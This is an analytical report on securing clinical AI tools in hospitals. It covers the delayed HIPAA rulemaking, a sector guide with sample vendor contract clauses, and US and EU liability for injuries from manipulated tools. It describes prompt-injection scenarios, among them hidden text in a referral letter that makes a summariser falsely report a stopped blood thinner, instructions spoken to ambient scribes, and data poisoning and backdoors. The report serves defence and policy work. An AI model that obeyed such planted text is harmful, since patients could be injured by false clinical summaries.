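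The proposal would also require a vendor to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan. That would help in a ransomware attack, but the vendor would have no reason to activate the plan if someone manipulated a summariser.

HHS has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. In July 2026 it moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to the law firm DWT in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of care organisations for older people, says agencies use this label when they expect no regulatory action for at least 12 months.

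More than 100 health organisations, led by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, opposed the proposal in a letter, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027* (Beam and Brown, 2026) reports that HHS itself estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion.

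The EHR Association objects to the drafting of HHS's proposed rule, which would make hospitals follow "authoritative source" recommendations on passwords without naming a source (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026). The association represents EHR companies, which would have to meet the standard, but its point is fair because a hospital can't easily show that it has followed an unnamed source.

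DWT expects HHS to finalise only the less controversial parts of the proposal. The delay alone doesn't mean that HHS has abandoned it. HHS proposed changes to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule in January 2021, left them inactive for years and took them up again in 2026. GAO, Congress's audit office, had received the final version by 3 December, according to its *Department of Health and Human Services*. Those changes concern access to records and record sharing, and don't alter the security duties.

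### The Council's guide to buying AI

The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* gives the most detailed division of work between hospital and vendor, but following it is voluntary. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that advises the US government, published it in April 2026. The guide covers a tool from the first proposal to its retirement.

| Phase | What the hospital does | What the vendor contributes |
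| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Justify | Decides whether it needs AI and rates the possible harm | Nothing yet |
| 1. Assess | Asks about training data, suppliers and defences, including for tools already in use | An SBOM, a similar list of AI components, and test results |
| 2. Contract | Negotiates terms on data, updates, audits and incidents | A promise not to train models on the hospital's data without written consent |
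| 3. Install | Maps threats, tests with planted instructions, trains staff and starts with a pilot | Help with testing |
| 4. Monitor | Tracks errors and how often staff override the tool, and checks settings after updates | Release notes and warnings of declining performance |
| 5. Respond | Isolates the tool, saves evidence and identifies affected patients | Logs, technical help and a way back to an earlier version |
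| 6. Retire | Extracts its data and tests the replacement | At least 12 to 18 months' notice, and proof that it has deleted the data |

Phase 1 covers existing tools because hospitals often get AI without buying it, for example when an update adds it to a medical device or an EHR. The guide does not cover tools that hospitals build themselves or AI that staff use only for their own productivity.

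The rating in phase 0 decides how much checking a tool gets. A record summariser looks like a medium risk under the guide's written definitions, because it supports decisions that clinicians make. The hospital can instead score the tool from 0 to 3 on each of five features. A summariser might score 3 for the harm a wrong answer could do, 2 for influence on decisions, 1 for autonomy, 3 for sensitive data and 1 for bias, for a total of 10, which is a high rating. When the two methods disagree, the guide tells hospitals to use the higher rating, so it is worth trying both.

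Neither method directly covers whether outsiders can write the text the tool reads, which matters more for prompt injection than most of the five features. The medium rating is also based on the assumptions that humans review every output and that validation catches errors, but physicians in simulations often failed to catch errors.

Phase 3 deals with manipulation most directly. The hospital tests the tool against prompt injection and treats its output as untrusted until it has been checked. For ambient scribes, the guide warns of instructions spoken aloud during a consultation, which Mindgard did not test on Heidi. Each agent should have its own identity and a record of its normal behaviour. AI may recommend changes to a patient's drugs but should not carry them out.

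The guide describes these duties as a shared responsibility, but the hospital does most of the work. In the guide's table of 36 activities, the vendor does part of the work in only four, three of them after an incident. Clinical leaders are only consulted, yet the guide's sample hospital policy requires every user to review the AI's output independently before using it. Clinicians are therefore responsible for the final check but have no formal part in choosing or testing the tool.

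### Terms on updates, incidents and secrecy

The guide includes 17 sample clauses for commercial contracts. The clause on updates requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of planned changes and to test them first in the hospital's test system. It also says that the "Customer reserves the right to delay or reject updates". This right protects a hospital from an untested model, but few vendors could honour it for a service that runs one version for all customers. Rejecting an update may also leave the hospital with a model that is easier to manipulate.

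The guide is inconsistent about urgent patches. Its main text suggests 72 hours' notice before a security patch, while its sample clause refers to emergency patches within 72 hours. A hospital that adopted the notice period could have to wait three days for a fix while attackers exploited a known flaw.

The guide's deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. Its contract checklist suggests 24 to 48 hours for security incidents, but the sample clause requires notice within 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others. All of these are far shorter than HIPAA's 60 days. The sample clause also covers "AI model failures" and "performance anomalies", so a vendor would have to report a manipulated summariser even if no data had leaked. The vendor must then "participate in joint incident response" and supply its logs.

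None of the 17 clauses sets a minimum time for keeping logs, so the vendor may no longer have them when the hospital asks. When a contract ends, the vendor has 30 days to return the hospital's data and must destroy what remains, including logs. Poisoning can take months to detect, so a hospital changing vendors should collect the logs before the old vendor deletes them.

None of the sample commercial clauses mentions prompt injection by name. The security clause requires encryption, access logs, yearly penetration tests and timely patching, but a vendor could provide all of these while its summariser still followed planted instructions. Another clause requires test results on "adversarial robustness" but sets no pass mark. A hospital could add one, such as a maximum success rate on an agreed set of attacks, and require the vendor to repeat the test each time it changes the model.

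The confidentiality clause covers "security assessments, and performance benchmarks", so a hospital that found a way to manipulate its AI scribe might break the contract by warning another hospital. A later clause protects reports to regulators but not warnings to other customers, which the contract should also allow.

Contracts also can't bind companies that haven't signed them. A vendor may promise 12 months' notice before retiring a product, but the developer of the underlying model could withdraw it sooner. The guide advises hospitals to plan for this risk. A more useful term would require the vendor to disclose how much notice the developer has promised.

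### Other voluntary guidance

On 1 June 2026 the Health Sector Coordinating Council released a second guide, on governing AI security across a whole organisation. According to *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), it covers everything from conventional predictive models to AI agents, and addresses data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Hospitals are meant to use it with the April guide. It deals with clinical safety and ethics only where they overlap with security, so a hospital still needs someone to decide whether a tool is good for patients.

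The Council had also planned guides on secure design of AI medical devices and on responding to AI incidents. Neither seems to have appeared by October 2026. That month, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the sector's security, listed only the other two guides as published that year. Phase 5 of the April guide partly covers incident response.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Reporting is the most valuable addition for security. Hospitals would send de-identified reports to an independent body, such as a patient safety organisation, which could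 spot the same fault at several hospitals. The guidance is voluntary, but it would be far harder to ignore if the Joint Commission added it to its accreditation standards.

There appear to be no published figures for how many hospitals follow the Council's guides or the Joint Commission's guidance, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the security firm DNSFilter, which found that health organisations relied on AI systems they weren't monitoring carefully and that their security teams were overstretched. DNSFilter sells security products and benefits from that conclusion, but the finding fits the other surveys of unapproved AI in hospitals.

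Hospitals have one legal incentive to follow some voluntary security practices. Under a 2021 law, HHS must consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous year when it decides on penalties. These include a set of practices that the Council helped to write for HHS. But the EHR Association points out that the main documents in that set date from 2023, before most hospitals used generative AI. It is less clear whether following the new AI guides would earn the same credit.

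Hospitals also can't rely on federal EHR certification to fill the gap. In October 2026, HHS eased the certification requirements to save an estimated $1.5 billion, though the changes were less sweeping than those it first proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). A hospital that wants information about an AI feature in its EHR should ask for it in the contract.

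### Whether small hospitals can carry these duties

The April guide's full vendor questionnaire has 69 questions, but the guide offers small and rural hospitals a shorter baseline set. The shorter set reduces paperwork, but a manipulated summary can do as much harm in a 25-bed hospital as in a large one.

The guide's table of roles also makes six kinds of executive accountable for different tasks, including separate heads of information security, privacy, compliance and procurement. A small hospital may not have all of these executives, and one or two people may do several of the jobs.

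Testing updates could by itself overwhelm a hospital's staff. Suppose a hospital has six AI tools, each updated monthly, and each update takes four hours to test. Testing would then take 288 hours a year, or about seven working weeks. These numbers are invented, but a hospital with more tools or more thorough clinical checks would need longer.

In June 2024 Microsoft and Google offered rural hospitals free or discounted security services through a White House programme. Three months later, fewer than a quarter were using them, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). Participation has since grown, and Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative* reports that more than 700, roughly a third of US rural hospitals, had joined Microsoft's part of the programme after about 18 months. Joining doesn't show that a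 hospital has fixed its security problems. Microsoft's programme also aims to expand rural hospitals' access to AI, so it may add tools that they then have to secure.

Experts interviewed by Connecticut Public (2024) said the original offer did not address flaws in other companies' software or the need for staff to monitor the systems. Both gaps matter for AI because most clinical tools come from outside vendors and someone has to read the alerts.

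Project Lifeline 250, a six-month federal pilot that began in South Carolina, offers rural hospitals free services from technology companies (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). Officials will also use it to evaluate tools for the whole country (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*). Six months is long enough to learn whether a product works in a small hospital, but probably not whether the hospital can keep it running once the free help ends.

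A small hospital should start with the basics that ASPR recommends: a second proof of identity at login, an inventory of systems, prompt patching and an incident plan. For AI tools, the simplest further protection is to deny them write access, which takes one decision and almost no monitoring.

Some small hospitals already use an EHR that a larger hospital group hosts for them. The larger group could test each AI update once for all of them, which would cost far less than having every hospital repeat the work. The small hospitals would then depend on the larger group's judgement and security.

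### Shared monitoring

Shared monitoring centres, like the central units the Dresden review recommends, would spread the cost of specialists across many hospitals. NHS England runs a national centre of this kind for ordinary cyberattacks, which watches for threats across the health service. In the United States, Health-ISAC passes warnings between its members, but each hospital still has to monitor its own AI tools.

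A centre for AI tools would need different information from one that looks for ransomware, because network traffic doesn't show that a summary has left out a diagnosis. The centre would have to see what the tools read and wrote, which means collecting patient records from hundreds of hospitals. That would make it a business associate of every US hospital it served and an attractive target for thieves.

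Hospitals that test their tools every week on invented cases could avoid most of that by all using the same cases and sending only the answers to the centre. If one hospital's summariser started recommending a different drug from the others, staff at the centre would know which hospital to investigate. The comparison would not reveal a fault that every hospital shared from the start.

Vendors are a better source of information about attacks on individual patients, since they already hold the text. A vendor could tell the centre that its screen had blocked similar planted instructions at four hospitals, without sending any patient's record. Vendors may hesitate to report their own weaknesses, so hospitals would have to require reporting in their contracts, with an exception to the confidentiality clause that lets the centre warn everyone else.

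## Who is liable when a manipulated tool harms a patient

Regulations and contracts set security duties in advance, but tort law, the part of civil law that covers compensation for injuries, determines who pays when a patient is harmed.

In the earlier example, a family doctor refers a man with anaemia to a bowel clinic. If he also takes a blood thinner, text hidden in the referral letter could make the AI summary state that he stopped taking it last year. A specialist who relies on the summary might then remove a polyp without having him pause the drug, and he could bleed so badly that he needs surgery.

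No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by someone manipulating a clinical AI tool. The closest guidance comes from a few decisions about ordinary software errors. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a badly designed ordering screen could influence a case about an LLM.

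### The specialist

The man's most obvious claim is for malpractice. He would have to prove that the specialist owed him a duty of care, that the specialist fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful specialist would have done in the same situation, and expert witnesses from the same field usually describe it to the court.

The patient's claim looks strong because specialists routinely ask about blood thinners before removing a polyp, and asking him would have exposed the mistake. A claim would be harder to win if the summary had left out something he couldn't have known, such as an abnormality on an old scan. The dispute would then be about whether a careful specialist would have opened the original letter.

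The specialist could cite the evidence that clinicians often miss AI errors to argue that most colleagues would have been misled too. That defence might fail, because courts have occasionally found a whole profession's usual practice careless. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 Alabama case that Mello and Guha describe, heart-screening software wrongly classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves.

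The standard of care may change as AI spreads. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), it may come to include AI, and Mello and Guha suggest that not adopting AI tools could eventually look harmful. For now, a doctor is probably safest following ordinary practice, whatever an AI tool suggests.

### The hospital

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Many US doctors are independent contractors, though, so an injured patient might also need to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by installing an AI summariser without testing it. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that hospitals have their own duty to maintain safe equipment and adopt adequate rules for care, though not every state goes that far.

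Some claims of this kind can avoid malpractice law, which in many states sets shorter filing deadlines, requires an expert's certificate or limits damages. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence because the software managed administrative functions, according to Mello and Guha. A similar argument might work against a hospital that left a known flaw in its summariser unpatched.

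The man would still have to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. The voluntary guide's recommendation that hospitals test AI tools with planted instructions would help him show what a careful hospital does. But if the hospital had run that test and the tool had passed, he would have trouble proving that the hospital was careless.

### The attacker's crime

Whoever planted the text is liable too, but the man may never find out who did it, and an attacker may have no money to pay. The other defendants could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation, meaning that it was so independent of their own carelessness that the law should blame only the criminal. US courts generally reject this argument when the crime is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen employees' data from a Pennsylvania hospital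 group, and the state's highest court held that their crime did not relieve the group of its duty to protect the data.

The same reasoning should apply to planted text, which a screening filter is meant to catch. Each published experiment and official warning also makes it harder for a vendor to call the attack unforeseeable.

The closest case involving a patient is a lawsuit over a 2019 ransomware attack on Springhill Medical Center in Alabama. A mother sued the hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during the attack, alleging that it had kept staff from seeing the baby's heart-rate readings at the nurses' station. The case doesn't seem to have produced a ruling on whether the attackers' crime broke the chain of causation between the hospital's conduct and the death.

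Even if the patient proves causation, he may receive less because a criminal attacker shares the fault. Suppose a jury sets his losses at $1 million and assigns half the fault to the attacker, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the vendor. Some states would make each defendant pay only its own share, leaving him with $500,000 if the attacker never pays. Others would make the hospital and vendor cover the attacker's share as well.

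### If the FDA has cleared the tool

Few record summarisers count as medical devices. If this one did, and its vendor had obtained 510(k) clearance from the FDA, the malpractice claim would be the same. The hospital could more easily argue that buying the tool was reasonable, but clearance would not excuse careless installation or ignored warnings.

The man could also bring a product liability claim, which holds a manufacturer responsible for an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Mello and Guha found that patients have to show how and why the software made an error, not only that it made one. Most states also require them to identify a reasonable, safer design and show that the injury was foreseeable. All of this is difficult because AI models are opaque.

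Harm caused by planted text may be easier to prove than harm from most AI errors, because the jury can see the cause. If the hospital has kept the letter and the vendor still has the same version of the tool, an expert can run the letter through it with and without the hidden text and compare the summaries. If either has deleted its copy, the man could have a good claim but no way to prove it. He could also point to a safer design, in which ordinary software copies a patient's medicines into the summary from pharmacy records instead of the model writing that part.

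The vendor would probably defend its warnings under the learned intermediary rule, by which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually fulfils its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is expected to pass the relevant risks on to the patient. The vendor could point to an instruction to check summaries against the notes. The man could answer that the vendor should have warned the specialist specifically that text inside a letter can change the summary. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's highest court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. That duty suits AI tools, because the hospital decides which records they read. No court appears to have applied the learned intermediary rule to an AI summary.

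The vendor might also argue federal preemption, which prevents states from adding to certain federal requirements and can stop patients from suing under state law. The strength of this defense depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process for high-risk products. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a 510(k) device, partly because 510(k) review assesses whether a device is equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices came through 510(k), so their vendors have much less protection.

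Under section 524B, the FDA now reviews the security of 510(k) devices as well, so a vendor could argue that a state jury may not demand more. The argument looks weak, since section 524B applies to every cyber device and the court in *Lohr* gave weight to how general the federal rules were. No court appears to have decided the point. Even if this preemption defence succeeded, the man could still claim that the vendor broke the federal rules, where state law imposes the same duty.

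### If no regulator reviewed the tool

If the vendor instead sells the summariser outside the device rules, the claim against the specialist is unchanged. But the hospital's own testing matters more, because no regulator has checked the product and the hospital can't point to anyone else's review.

The vendor loses the preemption defence but can argue instead that software is not a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to software. Mello and Guha describe a non-medical case in which the court dismissed design claims on the grounds that algorithms are not products and that liability could interfere with free speech.

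Other courts have been more willing to let claims over software design proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let a patient's family pursue a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled treatment when they had not. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, treating the app as a product for those claims. Courts seem to be moving in this direction, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

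If the summariser is not a product, the man can still sue the vendor for negligence. Mello and Guha found that some courts have allowed such claims against developers. But in *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The software licence gave physicians responsibility for the final decision, and the developer did not count as a health care provider under state law.

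Many vendors of summarisers could argue that the professional using the tool caused the injury. A vendor can keep decision support software outside the FDA's rules by letting professionals check the basis for its recommendations, and the same feature supports this argument. An injured patient's best reply is that showing a doctor the sources doesn't protect patients if the doctor has no reason to suspect that the summary is wrong.

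When the tool is an ambient scribe, the doctor bears more of the blame, having heard the conversation and signed the note. If a second doctor later relies on the false note, the first doctor, the hospital and the scribe's vendor could all be sued.

### If the hospital built the tool

If the hospital built its own summariser on a general model accessed through the developer's online service, the malpractice claim stays the same. The claim against the hospital becomes much more important, because the hospital chose the model, wrote the standing instructions and decided how much testing was enough. It probably holds most of the evidence, so the man could ask it directly for the tests and logs.

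In the United States, a product liability claim against the hospital would probably fail. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies to businesses that sell products, and courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service. The man could try to sue the model developer, which would answer that it sold a general tool and that the maker of a sound component is not usually responsible for a dangerous finished product it did not help design. He could reply that a model that follows planted text is not a sound component. No court appears to have ruled on this for an LLM in medicine.

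The man could be worst off if the hospital belongs to a state or local government, because many states limit damages against public bodies or shield them from some claims. There might then be no vendor to pay the rest.

### When no doctor decides

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals raises a different problem, because the AI is meant to renew most prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary, described in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen ask whether the system should have gone through FDA review as a device and whether it could breach federal misbranding laws, which require a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones.

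The commentary discusses risks to patients, the balance between state and federal power, and the potential benefits if the pilot helps people keep taking their medicines. Removing the doctor would leave an injured patient with nobody to sue for malpractice unless a court or the state decided that the company itself was practising medicine. The vendor would also lose a defence, because the learned intermediary rule would make little sense without a doctor. If a renewal were manipulated, the case would then focus mainly on the vendor's design and the state's conditions.

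### Indemnities and liability caps

The man has no contract with the vendor, so a limit agreed between vendor and hospital does not normally reduce what he can claim from either. That limit can still affect who bears the loss afterwards. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims.

Suppose a court awards the man $2 million and finds the hospital and vendor equally at fault, and the hospital pays him in full. Without a contract, the hospital could normally recover $1 million from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, $150,000, the hospital recovers only that amount and bears the other $1.85 million. If the hospital also promised to indemnify the vendor against patients' claims, it bears the whole $2 million. The figures are invented, but the clauses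 are ordinary.

Vendors have fair reasons for these terms. A subscription costs little compared with the cost of a serious injury, and a small company might be unable to insure against unlimited claims from hundreds of hospitals. The vendor also doesn't choose which letters the tool reads or how carefully doctors check its output. Hospitals answer that they can't inspect or repair the model, while the vendor can fix a weakness for every customer at once. A low liability cap gives the vendor less financial reason to do that.

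Mello and Guha note that many AI companies are competing for hospital contracts and advise hospitals to use that bargaining power. They suggest that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. A manipulated summary fits both descriptions, since the output is wrong but the harmful text arrived in the hospital's own mail. A hospital should therefore ask for a clause that covers planted instructions and poisoned data, with a separate, higher liability cap. Mello and Guha also suggest specifying minimum insurance, because an indemnity from a small vendor may be worthless without it.

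Small hospitals have less bargaining power and may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. A hospital that can't tell what an accident would cost has good reason to delay using AI, and Gerke argues in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that unclear liability could slow safe adoption.

### When the government sues over security claims

The US government can act against a company that misleads it about security even if no patient has been hurt. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money. A whistleblower can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

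In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a whistleblower case. The whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored security flaws in its products and misrepresented them in connection with federal contracts and grants, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*. The government contended that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on that argument.

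The case relied on the FDA's older quality rules, not on section 524B. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises device companies, argues that section 524B gives the government a clearer route, because companies now make specific statements about security when they apply to sell a device. A vendor that falsely told the FDA it had tested for data poisoning would be an obvious target.

The Act can apply to software that is not a medical device. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, an EHR vendor, agreed to pay $155 million over allegations that it had concealed its software's failure to meet federal certification requirements. States can also act against misleading claims. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised hospital patients' records, over allegedly inaccurate statements about how rarely the AI made things up. That case concerned accuracy, but a false claim that a summariser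 resists planted text could lead to similar action.

These settlements don't compensate injured patients, but they may help them indirectly, since a whistleblower's complaint can reveal internal documents showing that a company knew about a flaw. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some US senators to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced AI models that are misused.

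### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon settle several questions that US courts have left open. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if no one proves they were careless.

| Question | United States | New EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes, including cloud services and AI systems |
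| Must the patient prove how it failed? | Usually | A court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows it is likely |
| Does the attacker's role reduce the vendor's liability? | In some states | No, if the product was defective |
| Can a contract weaken the patient's claim against the vendor? | A licence helped defeat one in Alabama | No |
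| Can a hospital be liable as the maker of its own tool? | Probably not | Yes |

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider security requirements, and a security weakness can by itself make a product defective. The vendor can't remedy a defect by adding a warning, so a notice telling doctors to check every summary would not be enough.

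It is harder to say how much resistance to planted text people are entitled to expect, since every LLM can be fooled to some degree. The man could point to other vendors' safer designs, but under the directive a court cannot find a product defective only because a better one exists. He would do better to show that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule, which creates a presumption of defect. Article 15 of the AI Act could be such a rule once it applies to medical devices.

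If an injured patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant records in a form the patient can understand. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires.

A vendor could still argue that the summary is information, which the directive excludes from its definition of a product, as it does the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained a harmful health tip. The argument looks weaker for an AI tool, because the fault lies in how the software processed the letter, and the directive expressly covers software. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new law.

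Vendors also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence is hard to use for planted text, because that attack is well documented. It is stronger for a backdoor that entered the model through another company's training data, since poisoned models can pass standard tests.

The patient could sue both the vendor and the model developer, because the directive covers makers of defective components and holds each party responsible for an injury liable for all of it. Vendors remain liable for defects that arise after sale through updates they control, and for failing to supply necessary security updates. A vendor can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker, but it can avoid liability for a security flaw if it supplied an update to fix it and the hospital didn't install the update.

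A hospital that builds its own summariser may become a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also covers products made to deliver publicly funded services, so public hospitals are not exempt. A hospital that only uses a bought tool is in a different position. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a commentary for small businesses, argues that internal use of AI does not make a company a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a hospital becomes one if it only writes instructions for a commercial model. A hospital that substantially modifies a bought product can also become liable as its manufacturer.

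Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital can't use it to recover its own losses from a vendor. Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and against hospitals that used a bought tool carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, found lawmakers divided over reviving such rules.

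### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. A summariser already on sale stays under the older rules until a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a modification.

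All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In about August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Italy's draft decree was in committee hearings in September, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026). At least four countries are therefore ready, and others may have finished during the autumn.

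Delay matters to patients because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until national law puts it into effect. If a newly released summariser injured the man in Austria in January 2027, and parliament hadn't acted, he would have to rely on the 1988 product liability law. Judges should interpret that law in line with the directive where the law's wording allows. He might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

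National laws will also differ. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany allows it in most cases. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumptions, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. A patient harmed by a backdoored model could therefore win a claim in Finland but lose it in Germany.

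Northern Ireland must apply the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't mention software. A patient in London might therefore have to argue that the summariser is a product, which a patient in Belfast would not need to do.
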